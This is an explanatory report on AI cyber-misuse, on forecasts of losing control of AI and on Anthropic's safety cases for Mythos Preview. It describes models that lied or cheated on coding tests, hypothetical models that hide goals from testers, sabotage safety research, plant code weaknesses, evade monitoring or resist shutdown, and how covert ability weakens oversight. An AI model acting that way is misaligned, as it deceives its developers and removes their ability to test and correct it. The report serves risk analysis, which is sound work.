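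Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other models to have similar skills soon, perhaps including models from developers who cared less about safety.

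Anthropic gave the model to 11 large partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also wanted time to build safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was extending access to about 150 more organisations. In October it gave vetted security professionals access to its strongest models, with fewer automatic blocks on their requests.

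Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several hacking tests and its launch had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) replies that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and estimated that the version partners received was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months.

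Epoch AI's estimate mostly reflects skill at exploiting flaws. The evidence on finding them is weaker, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and that much extra searching would have found more flaws with older models too. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Even so, Epoch AI concludes that if everyone had such a model, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

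### Which models attackers have used

Anthropic has found little misuse of its most capable models. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The only case involving the stronger Fable or Mythos models was illicit distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities.

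The weaker models were enough for serious crime. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used Claude throughout its operations and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents did almost all of the work when criminals connected with the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

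Anthropic defines "uplift" as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. This is broader than a better chance of completing one task. For example, it includes the added harm when a skilled burglar who would have got in anyway uses AI to rob many more victims in a week.

Several things could explain why the strongest models are nearly absent. Few criminals could get hold of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had put extra safeguards on both families. The company may also have missed some misuse, and it cannot see what people do with other developers' models. The cases do show that a criminal's choice of model depends on which ones they can get access to. A forecast could therefore overstate harm in the short run if it is based on the best model in existence, or understate it if it assumes criminals need the best model.

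Governments have since reported attacks that they attribute to AI-enabled tools. In November 2026, Canada discovered a break-in to its export permit system. BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada's military export system, government says* reports that it affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents. According to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026), Canadian officials said that many of the techniques and weaknesses involved in such attacks are well known, but that AI lets attackers find and use them more quickly. Attackers reportedly also targeted the European Commission with a free, openly available program that uses a language model to run attacks.

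### Is safety a property of the model?

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is mostly not a property of the model, because whether a text is harmful usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. A phishing email can read exactly like an honest marketing email. The danger comes from its link and the sender's intent, so an email filter or a web browser is better placed to stop it than the model that wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences against misuse outside the model. They would also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do with other tools.

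Much of the evidence suggests that harm depends heavily on who uses a model and how, as well as on its capability. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had models with expert-level scores, but their surroundings and inexperience still determined most of the outcome. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse and found that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise the AI's work, rather than in technical skill. On cyber defence, the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports that many models at or near the frontier are about equally good at scanning code, and that the system around them matters more.

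Critics reply that some capabilities can outpace defences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company takes 30 days to repair a newly discovered flaw and attackers need 60 days to exploit it. A better model that cuts the attackers' time to 40 days does no harm, because the company still repairs the flaw first. A model that cuts it to 20 days leaves the company exposed for 10 days, and one that cuts it to 5 leaves it exposed for 25. The harm depends on how fast the defenders are, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and none of these models would leave the company exposed if it repaired flaws within 5 days. But if the company can't speed up in time, how long it is vulnerable depends on the model's capability.

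Recent events make the reply more convincing for hacking than it was in 2024. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The NCSC now urges organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, but many can't because they run old, hard-to-repair systems.

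Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws before releasing their software. Drew Breunig, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), concludes from AISI's results that to secure a system, its owner has to spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. If he is right, a rich software company may end up safer than before, but a small hospital with access to the same model may not.

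Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits everyday misuse such as spam and phishing, where filters already exist and keep improving. It fits less well where a defence takes months or years to build. A new vaccine also takes much longer to reach a population than a new filter takes to reach a mail server. Anthropic drew on both sides of the argument when it restricted Mythos Preview because defences were not ready and used the delay to improve them.

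### What refusal training prevents

Refusal training stops people who ask openly for something plainly harmful and have neither the skill nor the patience to get round a refusal. There may be many such people, so the training prevents real harm.

Refusal works less well when the harm is not visible in the request. A security engineer and an attacker may both ask a model to find the flaws in a program. If the model refuses both, the engineer can't repair the program, and if it helps both, the attacker gets in. Anthropic deals with this by vetting security professionals to check who is asking, information the model usually lacks.

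Refusal training does not stop determined attackers either. The Russian espionage group used models that Anthropic had trained to refuse, and the company says sophisticated groups continually test its safeguards. Identity checks can fail too. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Monitoring and account bans ended many of these operations, but often only after the attackers had stolen data.

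All these measures depend on the developer controlling the model. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download a copy and run it privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer then can't monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. The copy still has its refusal training, but people with the weights can often undo it easily. In AISI's own hacking tests, safeguards hardly hindered the open models.

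The best open models are only months behind closed ones at hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and about as well on simulated network attacks as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. That lag of four to seven months is down from six to ten through most of 2025. It may not hold for the large jump that came with Mythos Preview, and AISI warns against applying it to fields other than hacking. But if open models do keep up, the safeguards on a closed model mainly give defenders a few months to prepare.

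The length of that delay also matters for the biology forecast. The experts' estimate of 0.4% assumed both that the leading models would stay closed and that DNA companies would screen their orders. If a model that could teach half of non-experts to make influenza had public weights, refusal training would offer little protection, and much more would depend on the screening.

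## How far do forecasts of losing control depend on how hard alignment is?

Forecasts of losing control depend a great deal on how hard alignment is. But forecasters who agree about that can still give forecasts that differ tenfold, because they disagree about when powerful systems will arrive and whether people could contain one that went wrong.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known forecast with explicit assumptions is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith (2021) wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be.

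The systems he has in mind can outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. Such a system can be dangerous without hating anyone, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any long-term goal, and a system with the wrong goal may try to get them. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence.

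The argument has six premises. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, in brief | Mainly about | Probability | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | Capability | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | Incentives | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | Alignment | 40% | 12.8% |
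| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | Alignment and society's response | 65% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Society's response and capability | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | Values | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all the premises. He warns readers not to rely heavily on the numbers, since his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

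The labels in the second column are approximate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument similarly, with separate claims about capability, power-seeking and consequences, but premise 3 is only partly about alignment. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. He is less sure that it will be difficult to build one that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, where people can limit its abilities and monitor it. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and developers to have reasons not to deploy a system they doubt. Someone could therefore think that alignment in the strict sense is far from solved and still give premise 3 a low probability.

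### Changing one assumption at a time

If the alignment premise has a probability of 10% instead of 40%, the total falls to 1.3%. At 80%, it rises to about 10%. Progress since 2021, including in hacking, is a good reason to raise the probability of the timing premise. But raising it from 65% to 95% increases the total to only 7.5%, and even certainty would increase it to only 7.9% (see the table's last column), because 65% was already fairly close to certainty. The alignment premise and premise 5 have the most room to raise the forecast, since certainty about either one would multiply it by 2.5.

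These calculations keep the other premises fixed, which is unrealistic. If alignment turns out to be harder than Carlsmith thought, developers will probably miss more failures and find them harder to correct. If someone raises premise 3 to 80% and, for the same reason, premise 4 to 90% and premise 5 to 60%, the total becomes 21%, twice what changing premise 3 alone would give. Faster progress could have a similar effect by leaving less time to solve alignment. Changing one number at a time therefore probably understates how much the forecast depends on both the difficulty of alignment and the speed of progress.

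A forecast that depends on six premises is easier to lower than to raise, because a sceptic who is confident that one premise is false can accept the other five and still reach a probability close to zero.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the argument, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021, later updated) collects 12 of the reviews. The reviewers' overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment also put the questions to 21 superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The table shows some of the answers, with the premises in the same order as before.

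| Forecaster | 1. Timing | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment | 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
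| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters (group median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's and Thorstad's forecasts are near opposite ends of the range, yet they almost agree about timing. Their estimates differ by a factor of 750 on alignment and by a factor of 190 on whether the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power. Thorstad wanted a better argument that such systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that people would lose power permanently.

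Aschenbrenner gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for alignment, incentives and trillion-dollar damage, but his total is about ten times lower. He expected slower progress, and he thought people could correct failures fairly easily with the help of AI and other new technology, unless capabilities jumped suddenly or AI systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. He also thought any systems people failed to correct would probably have values only subtly different from ours.

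The anonymous engineer was more pessimistic about alignment than Kokotajlo but gave a total of only 2%, mostly because they expected early warnings to prevent trillion-dollar failures. Wallace's total was also 2%, mainly because of timing. If he had used Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise, his total would have been about 11%. He suspected that nobody could build such systems without understanding their goals, which would make capability and alignment advance together. Developers have since built far more capable models without fully understanding what goes on inside them, which is some evidence against this.

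The superforecasters thought alignment was harder than Carlsmith did, and they thought the systems were more likely to arrive. Multiplying their medians for the first four premises gives a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage, not far from Carlsmith's 14%. But they gave a 5% chance that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power, where he gave 40%. They also thought it less likely that such a loss would count as a catastrophe. Carlsmith discusses their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) and regards that last question as partly one of ethics. Their reviews made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he did not move far towards theirs.

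Excluding Thorstad's 0.1%, the reviewers' figures for the alignment premise range from 15% to 95%, while their figures for timing range from 10% to more than 99%. Alignment is a large source of disagreement, but not the only one. Some of the timing figures date from 2021, and the reviewers may have changed them since.

### Does multiplying premises bias the answer?

Nate Soares, who gave the highest estimate of the 12, argues that Carlsmith's method makes the answer too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he points out that people like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they tend to put each premise at around 50%. Whatever the subject, six premises at 50% multiply to about 1.6%, and three to 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Critics call this mistake the multi-stage fallacy, and *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* makes the same objection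 to another writer's five-stage estimate.

The bias is worst when one unknown fact affects several premises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, premises 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 70%, 80% and 60%. If it is easy, the probabilities are 10%, 30% and 10%. The chance that all three are true is then about 34% in the hard case and 0.3% in the easy one, or 17% on average. A forecaster who averages each premise separately gets 40%, 55% and 35%, which multiply to less than 8%. This understates the risk by more than half and doesn't show that nearly all of it comes from the hard case.

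Correct conditional probabilities would avoid this error, because learning that premise 3 is true should make the forecaster think alignment is probably hard. But people find it difficult to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Soares suspects he makes this mistake himself. His quick estimates gave 77% with three premises and 69% with six.

Carlsmith had anticipated part of the objection. He restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated both versions as reasons to expect things to go well. He admits that this is a weak check, because he was already used to the six-premise version and tried to keep his numbers consistent. Soares adds that the positive versions do not remove the bias, because they need only one premise to hold, which makes survival look easy. Soares would compare the case for catastrophe with a case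 for survival that also needs several things to go right. His example requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%.

In a reply printed alongside Soares's comments, Carlsmith says that some events do require many things to happen. The chance of being struck by lightning during a shark attack just after winning the lottery is tiny, and it would be wrong to estimate it in one step. A good breakdown has as many premises as the subject needs, and if several premises share a common cause, that cause should be a premise too. For his own argument, this suggests first asking how hard alignment is, then estimating the later premises separately for each answer.

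The superforecasters' answers suggest that the method affects the result. Multiplying their medians gives a risk of about 0.2%, but they put it at 1% when asked directly. Some of this gap may come from combining the medians of different people's answers, and the gap doesn't show which number is better. Still, a fivefold difference between two ways of asking the same group is as large as many disagreements about alignment.

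### Two groups that argued for eight weeks

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, investigated why informed people disagree so much about the danger of AI. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read background material, argued online and met in pairs by video to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

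The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. Some of those who became less worried credited the public and political reaction to GPT-4, not anything the sceptics had said. The researchers had chosen participants for their strong disagreement, so the gap between the groups is weak evidence of how far apart experts in general are.

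The groups agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Dividing each group's risk estimate by its probability of powerful AI gives roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. This calculation is crude because it uses medians, but it does not narrow the gap.

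They disagreed much more about speed. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups gave similar probabilities (40% and 30%) for a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI, including misuse, within the next thousand years. Many sceptics therefore expected AI to pose a serious danger, but much later.

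Part of the gap also came from how the study defined a catastrophe. Only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years counted, and many sceptics thought it would be extremely hard to kill everyone. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. That is a 32-fold difference, compared with about 170-fold for the stricter outcome.

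Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of the disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would still be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They do not calculate how much of the disagreement each one explains. The second is about alignment, while the first and third are mostly about capability.

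The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates most, weighted by how likely each answer was. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments without real examples, so they would become more worried if such a model were found. If none were found, the concerned group would be reassured, because several more years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing.

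No single question on the list would have explained more than about a tenth of the disagreement. Questions about alignment research mattered most to the concerned group, while those about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking mattered more to the sceptics. Evidence that alignment is difficult might therefore do little to persuade a sceptic who doubts that a misaligned system could kill everyone.

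### Pessimism without impossible alignment

Even the most pessimistic view allows that alignment may be possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would kill everyone if anyone built it with anything like present methods. In his earlier comments, Soares wrote that he expected alignment to be too hard to finish in the time between one team having a sufficiently capable system and someone deploying one. He did not expect it to be harder than any technical problem humanity had ever faced.

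The difficulty of alignment therefore has to be judged against the speed of progress. A problem that takes five years to solve may be manageable if developers have ten years with systems that are capable enough to be worth studying but not capable enough to take over, but it could be fatal if they have only one. Soares expects this period to be short because he thinks a small improvement in reasoning can bring a sudden increase in power. Carlsmith replies that he expects years of useful experiments with increasingly capable systems, which developers would first deploy in limited settings.

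Soares and Carlsmith both gave numbers for the three-premise version, and their totals were 77% and 5%. If Soares used Carlsmith's figure for timing and kept his own for the other two premises, his total would fall to 59%. Changing only the alignment figure would lower it to 28%, and changing only the figure for whether misaligned systems would go on to cause an existential catastrophe would lower it to 16%. This last premise accounts for the largest part of their disagreement. It covers both what the systems could do and whether people would stop them in time.

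Kokotajlo and Lifland later co-wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. In one ending, the leading developer keeps racing and misaligned AI kills humanity. In the other, the developer slows down, finds the problem and builds systems that people can control. The endings branch from the same point of technical progress, so they differ because of how people respond to signs of misalignment. Both authors had given Carlsmith's alignment premise 75%, but Lifland's overall estimate was less than half of Kokotajlo's.

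### Two researchers at Anthropic

Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger both work on alignment at Anthropic and agree on much of the evidence, but one sounds considerably more hopeful.

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike writes that he was getting nervous in early 2025, when several models trained heavily by trial and error lied or cheated on coding tests. Anthropic's automated audits then showed large improvements within six months, and models from OpenAI and Google also improved. Simple changes to training removed some kinds of misbehaviour almost entirely. Leike thinks that, at least for Anthropic's models, recognising the tests had only a small effect on these results.

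Leike also says that developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models do. Nobody has yet solved how to align a model whose work is beyond human understanding. He proposes that developers build a model that does alignment research as well as people do and that they have good reason to trust, then have it help align its more capable successors, so that they avoid facing the problem directly. He thinks such a model is close and that the transition will be gradual, which would let safeguards improve along with the models. One reader objected that closely related models may share the same subtle errors of judgement, whereas independent human researchers tend to catch one another's mistakes.

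In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger also considers most current models fairly well aligned. He worries that developers have mainly dealt with misbehaviour they could see. In early 2024, he named three ways training might make a model misaligned and estimated how likely each was to become a catastrophic problem.

- Training to predict text might produce a misaligned model by itself (5–10%, which he has since lowered to 1–5%).
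- Later training might bring out a misaligned character that the model had learned to imitate (10–15%).
- Training on long tasks in the real world might produce a model that pursues its own long-term goals (20–25%).

If these dangers were independent, which Hubinger doesn't claim, his 2024 estimates would imply a 32% to 43% chance that at least one became catastrophic. His revised estimate for the first danger, which had worried him least, lowers this to between 29% and 39%. He still considers the third the most serious, and he thinks developers have not yet done enough of the relevant training to learn much about it.

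Hubinger supports Leike's plan to automate alignment research, but he thinks people must also work on the hard parts themselves. The automated researcher may arrive too late, and developers may have to solve some of the hard problems before they can trust it.

### The positions compared

| Position | Assumption about capability | Assumption about alignment | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Power can grow suddenly | Too hard to solve in the time available | Near-certain catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence |
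| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Powerful systems are likely and may improve quickly | Probably hard | 65% and 30% by 2070, when they reviewed Carlsmith's argument |
| Hubinger | Models will outgrow direct human checking | Manageable so far, with the hard part ahead | Substantial risk, mostly from long-term training |
| Leike | Models will outgrow direct human checking, probably gradually | Unsolved, but looks solvable | Optimistic, without a number |
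| Sceptics in the Rosenberg study | Powerful AI by 2100, but a slow change in who holds power | People can probably solve it | 0.12% by 2100 |
| Wallace | Only a 10% chance of the relevant systems by 2070 | More likely than not to be manageable | 2% by 2070 |

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives a view of the evidence close to Leike's, but raises the same worry as thezvi, that alignment is improving too slowly for the higher stakes.

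How hard alignment turns out to be also depends on how much work people put into it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks governments and developers could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7% if they coordinated internationally and invested heavily in safety. Estimating the probability that alignment is hard therefore involves forecasting politics and budgets as well as making a technical judgement.

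### Which observations would tell them apart

All these views allow for several more years of rapid progress without a catastrophe, so reaching 2030 without one would do little to show which is right. One quiet year did similarly little to settle the argument over GPT-2. There is a separate dispute about whether safe behaviour in weak systems is evidence about stronger ones.

Better results on current alignment tests don't distinguish between the views very well either. They reassured Leike, who had feared that the scores would get worse. But Hubinger remains worried, even though he expects developers to be able to train away misbehaviour they can easily detect. In the Rosenberg study, neither faster progress on many capabilities nor larger economic effects was a strong crux.

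It would be more informative to train models on long-term tasks, such as running a business for profit, and see whether they develop misaligned goals, as Hubinger proposes. He suggests starting with models built for study, in which the researchers know what to look for. Leike's optimism would be harder to defend if such training often produced power-seeking that simple corrections could not remove. If the corrections kept working as the tasks grew longer, Hubinger's largest source of risk would look smaller.

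Success in supervising work that people can't check would also be informative. Leike reports little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, even though his team spent much of 2025 on the problem. Researchers can test supervision methods on questions whose answers they know but hide from the supervisors. Reliable success would support the plan of using AI to align its successors, though it would not prove the methods work where nobody knows the answer.

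Forecasts of losing control also depend on how society would respond to a serious accident. Soares expects it to fail to act on warnings, as he thinks it did after the coronavirus pandemic, when governments did not ban risky research on viruses. Carlsmith thinks that an AI system that killed 50 million people before humans regained control would lead to research bans and intense international coordination. He points to nuclear power, where much smaller disasters led to a strong public reaction. Soares agrees that such an event might change people's minds but doubts that it will happen, because a system able to do that much damage would probably be able to kill everyone else too. Smaller accidents would therefore be a better test of their disagreement. If governments and companies respond to those with lasting restrictions, Soares will have been too pessimistic about people, even if he is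 right about alignment.

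## How can a better-aligned model be more dangerous?

Forecasts of losing control mostly concern systems that nobody has built, but developers must also judge the risk from models they already run. In April 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, yet rated the overall risk from the model's own actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

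The model's system card says it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic model so far. To explain how a better-aligned model can be more dangerous, the card compares it to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide can put clients in more danger than a careless beginner, because people hire the expert for harder climbs and the expert can take them to more remote places.

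Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner guide leads walks on easy hills and makes a serious mistake on 1 trip in 50, and that 1 in 1,000 of those mistakes kills a client. An expert guide on high peaks makes a serious mistake on only 1 trip in 500, but 1 in 20 mistakes there is fatal. Over 10,000 trips, the beginner's mistakes cause 0.2 deaths on average and the expert's cause 1, so the expert's clients die five times as often even though the expert makes a tenth as many serious mistakes.

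### Skill, access and supervision

Anthropic's reasons for the higher rating fit the harm formula from the start of this report.

| Feature of Mythos Preview | In the comparison | Effect on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| It misbehaves less in tests | The guide is more careful | Fewer attempts |
| It is much better at programming and hacking, and so at getting round restrictions | The guide can reach more dangerous places | More attempts succeed, and each can do more harm |
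| It has the tools and permissions for most of the harmful actions Anthropic considered | Clients hire the guide for harder climbs | More opportunities, with more at stake |
| People leave it to work alone more than any earlier model | Clients follow without checking the route | More attempts succeed unnoticed |

Anthropic was assessing the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, the model might distort the results of safety research or leave a hidden weakness in code that a future model could exploit. The company concentrated on tampering that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. Only a model that does important work can cause this kind of harm, since a model has to take part in safety research to spoil it.

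A developer can choose how much access to give to a model. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and judged that this reduced the risk from outside use enough to leave that risk out of the assessment. Inside the company, however, staff used the model widely for research, security and training other models. Those are the jobs where a skilled model is most useful and where it could do the most harm of this kind.

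A risk can be "higher than for previous models" and still be very small, as it would be after a fivefold increase from one in a million. Anthropic's admissions about its own work are more worrying. While developing Mythos Preview, it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think they posed significant risks with a model of this ability, but it wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. The company was therefore relying partly on the model's limited ability to keep its mistakes from causing serious harm.

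### Grounds for calling a model safe

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe four arguments a developer can make that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe: the system is unable to cause one, control measures such as monitoring would stop it, it is trustworthy enough to behave well even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers have judged it safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to need more than the first argument as systems become more powerful.

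In the harm formula, inability means an attempt would almost never succeed, even without safeguards. Control also makes success unlikely, but only while the safeguards work. Trustworthiness means the model almost never makes an attempt.

Inability is usually the easiest of these to check. If a model fails at a task by a wide margin even after thorough elicitation, its alignment hardly matters. This argument no longer holds once a new model can do the task.

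A trustworthiness argument would still hold if the model became more capable, because a model that never attempts harm is safe at any level of skill. But it is much harder to support. Good behaviour in a test is evidence of trustworthiness only if the model is not behaving well just for the test. The developer can't assume that the model would not deceive the testers, because the test is meant to establish that. So the developer usually argues that the model can't yet deceive testers consistently. An argument about alignment can therefore depend on an argument about inability, and it may fail when the model becomes better at deception, even if nothing else about it changes.

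### Anthropic's assessments from February to August

Anthropic published its first full report on catastrophic risk under its current safety policy in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was its most capable model. The report rated four risks, and the reasons for the ratings were rather different.

| Risk | Rating in February | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible | No sign of dangerous goals, and too little skill at deception to hide them |
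| Automated research speeds up technology dangerously | Very low | Inability: the model was far from able to automate the research fully |
| People use a model to make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Control: filters, vetting of users and protection against theft |
| People use a model to make new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Inability: the model could not help well-resourced teams or beginners enough |

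Anthropic's case against sabotage by Opus 4.6 had four parts, two of them based on alignment. Earlier models and the way Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 gave the company little reason to expect dangerous goals, and its tests found none. The other two parts were based on the model's limited capabilities. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not undermine those tests, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks, and that it had limited ability to reason without leaving a readable trace or to carry out long software projects.

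By April, Anthropic was giving less weight to the continuity argument, which holds that a new model is probably aligned because similar earlier ones were. Its reason was that the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. Anthropic also wrote that it could not rely on limited access alone to rule out any of the six routes to harm it examined.

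Anthropic had also deliberately trained some misaligned models to see how easily its methods could go wrong. Small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. But these experiments used models from the Claude Sonnet 4 generation, which Anthropic said greatly limited its confidence that the result applied to Mythos Preview. Its more directly relevant review of the training tasks found none that seemed likely to reward the pursuit of power, although Anthropic knew the review had missed some tasks with other faults.

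The August report covers Mythos 5 and an internal model, Model 2, as they stood on 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. It added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The company later said that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known failings could be. The higher rating did not come from the discovery of a hidden goal.

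### Why so much depends on covert ability

Anthropic's August case opens with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company relies on to assess and limit a model's behaviour. Several of the case's other claims depend on this claim of inability.

| Claim in August | Why it needs the models to be bad at hiding |
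|---|---|
| Unknown severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely | Earlier models would have shown signs of it, and testing would have revealed it in the new ones |
| Expected harm from unknown misalignment in particular situations is low | A model would have to get many things right, unnoticed, to cause a catastrophe |
| The company would probably limit the harm from known misalignment | A model would probably need several attempts, and monitoring would catch at least one |

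Some invented numbers show how much difference the claim makes. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous hidden goal, and a model without one always passes the developer's tests. If a model with such a goal is bad at hiding it, the tests catch it 95% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of a hidden goal to about 0.6%. If it is good at hiding the goal, the tests catch it only 10% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%.

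The same skill also matters when the model is in use. Suppose monitoring stops 95% of attempts by a model that is bad at hiding and 10% of attempts by one that is good at it. The chance that the model has a hidden goal and that an attempt gets through is then about 0.03% in the first case and 8% in the second, which is about 300 times higher. A single change in the model's ability could therefore weaken both testing and monitoring, even though they look like separate layers of protection.

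Anthropic acknowledges this dependence. The first two limitations listed in the report are that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities and propensities may change suddenly with scale. Anthropic also thinks it only "somewhat likely" that it could limit the harm if a model were already misaligned across most situations without anyone knowing, so its reassurance comes mostly from thinking that this case is very unlikely.

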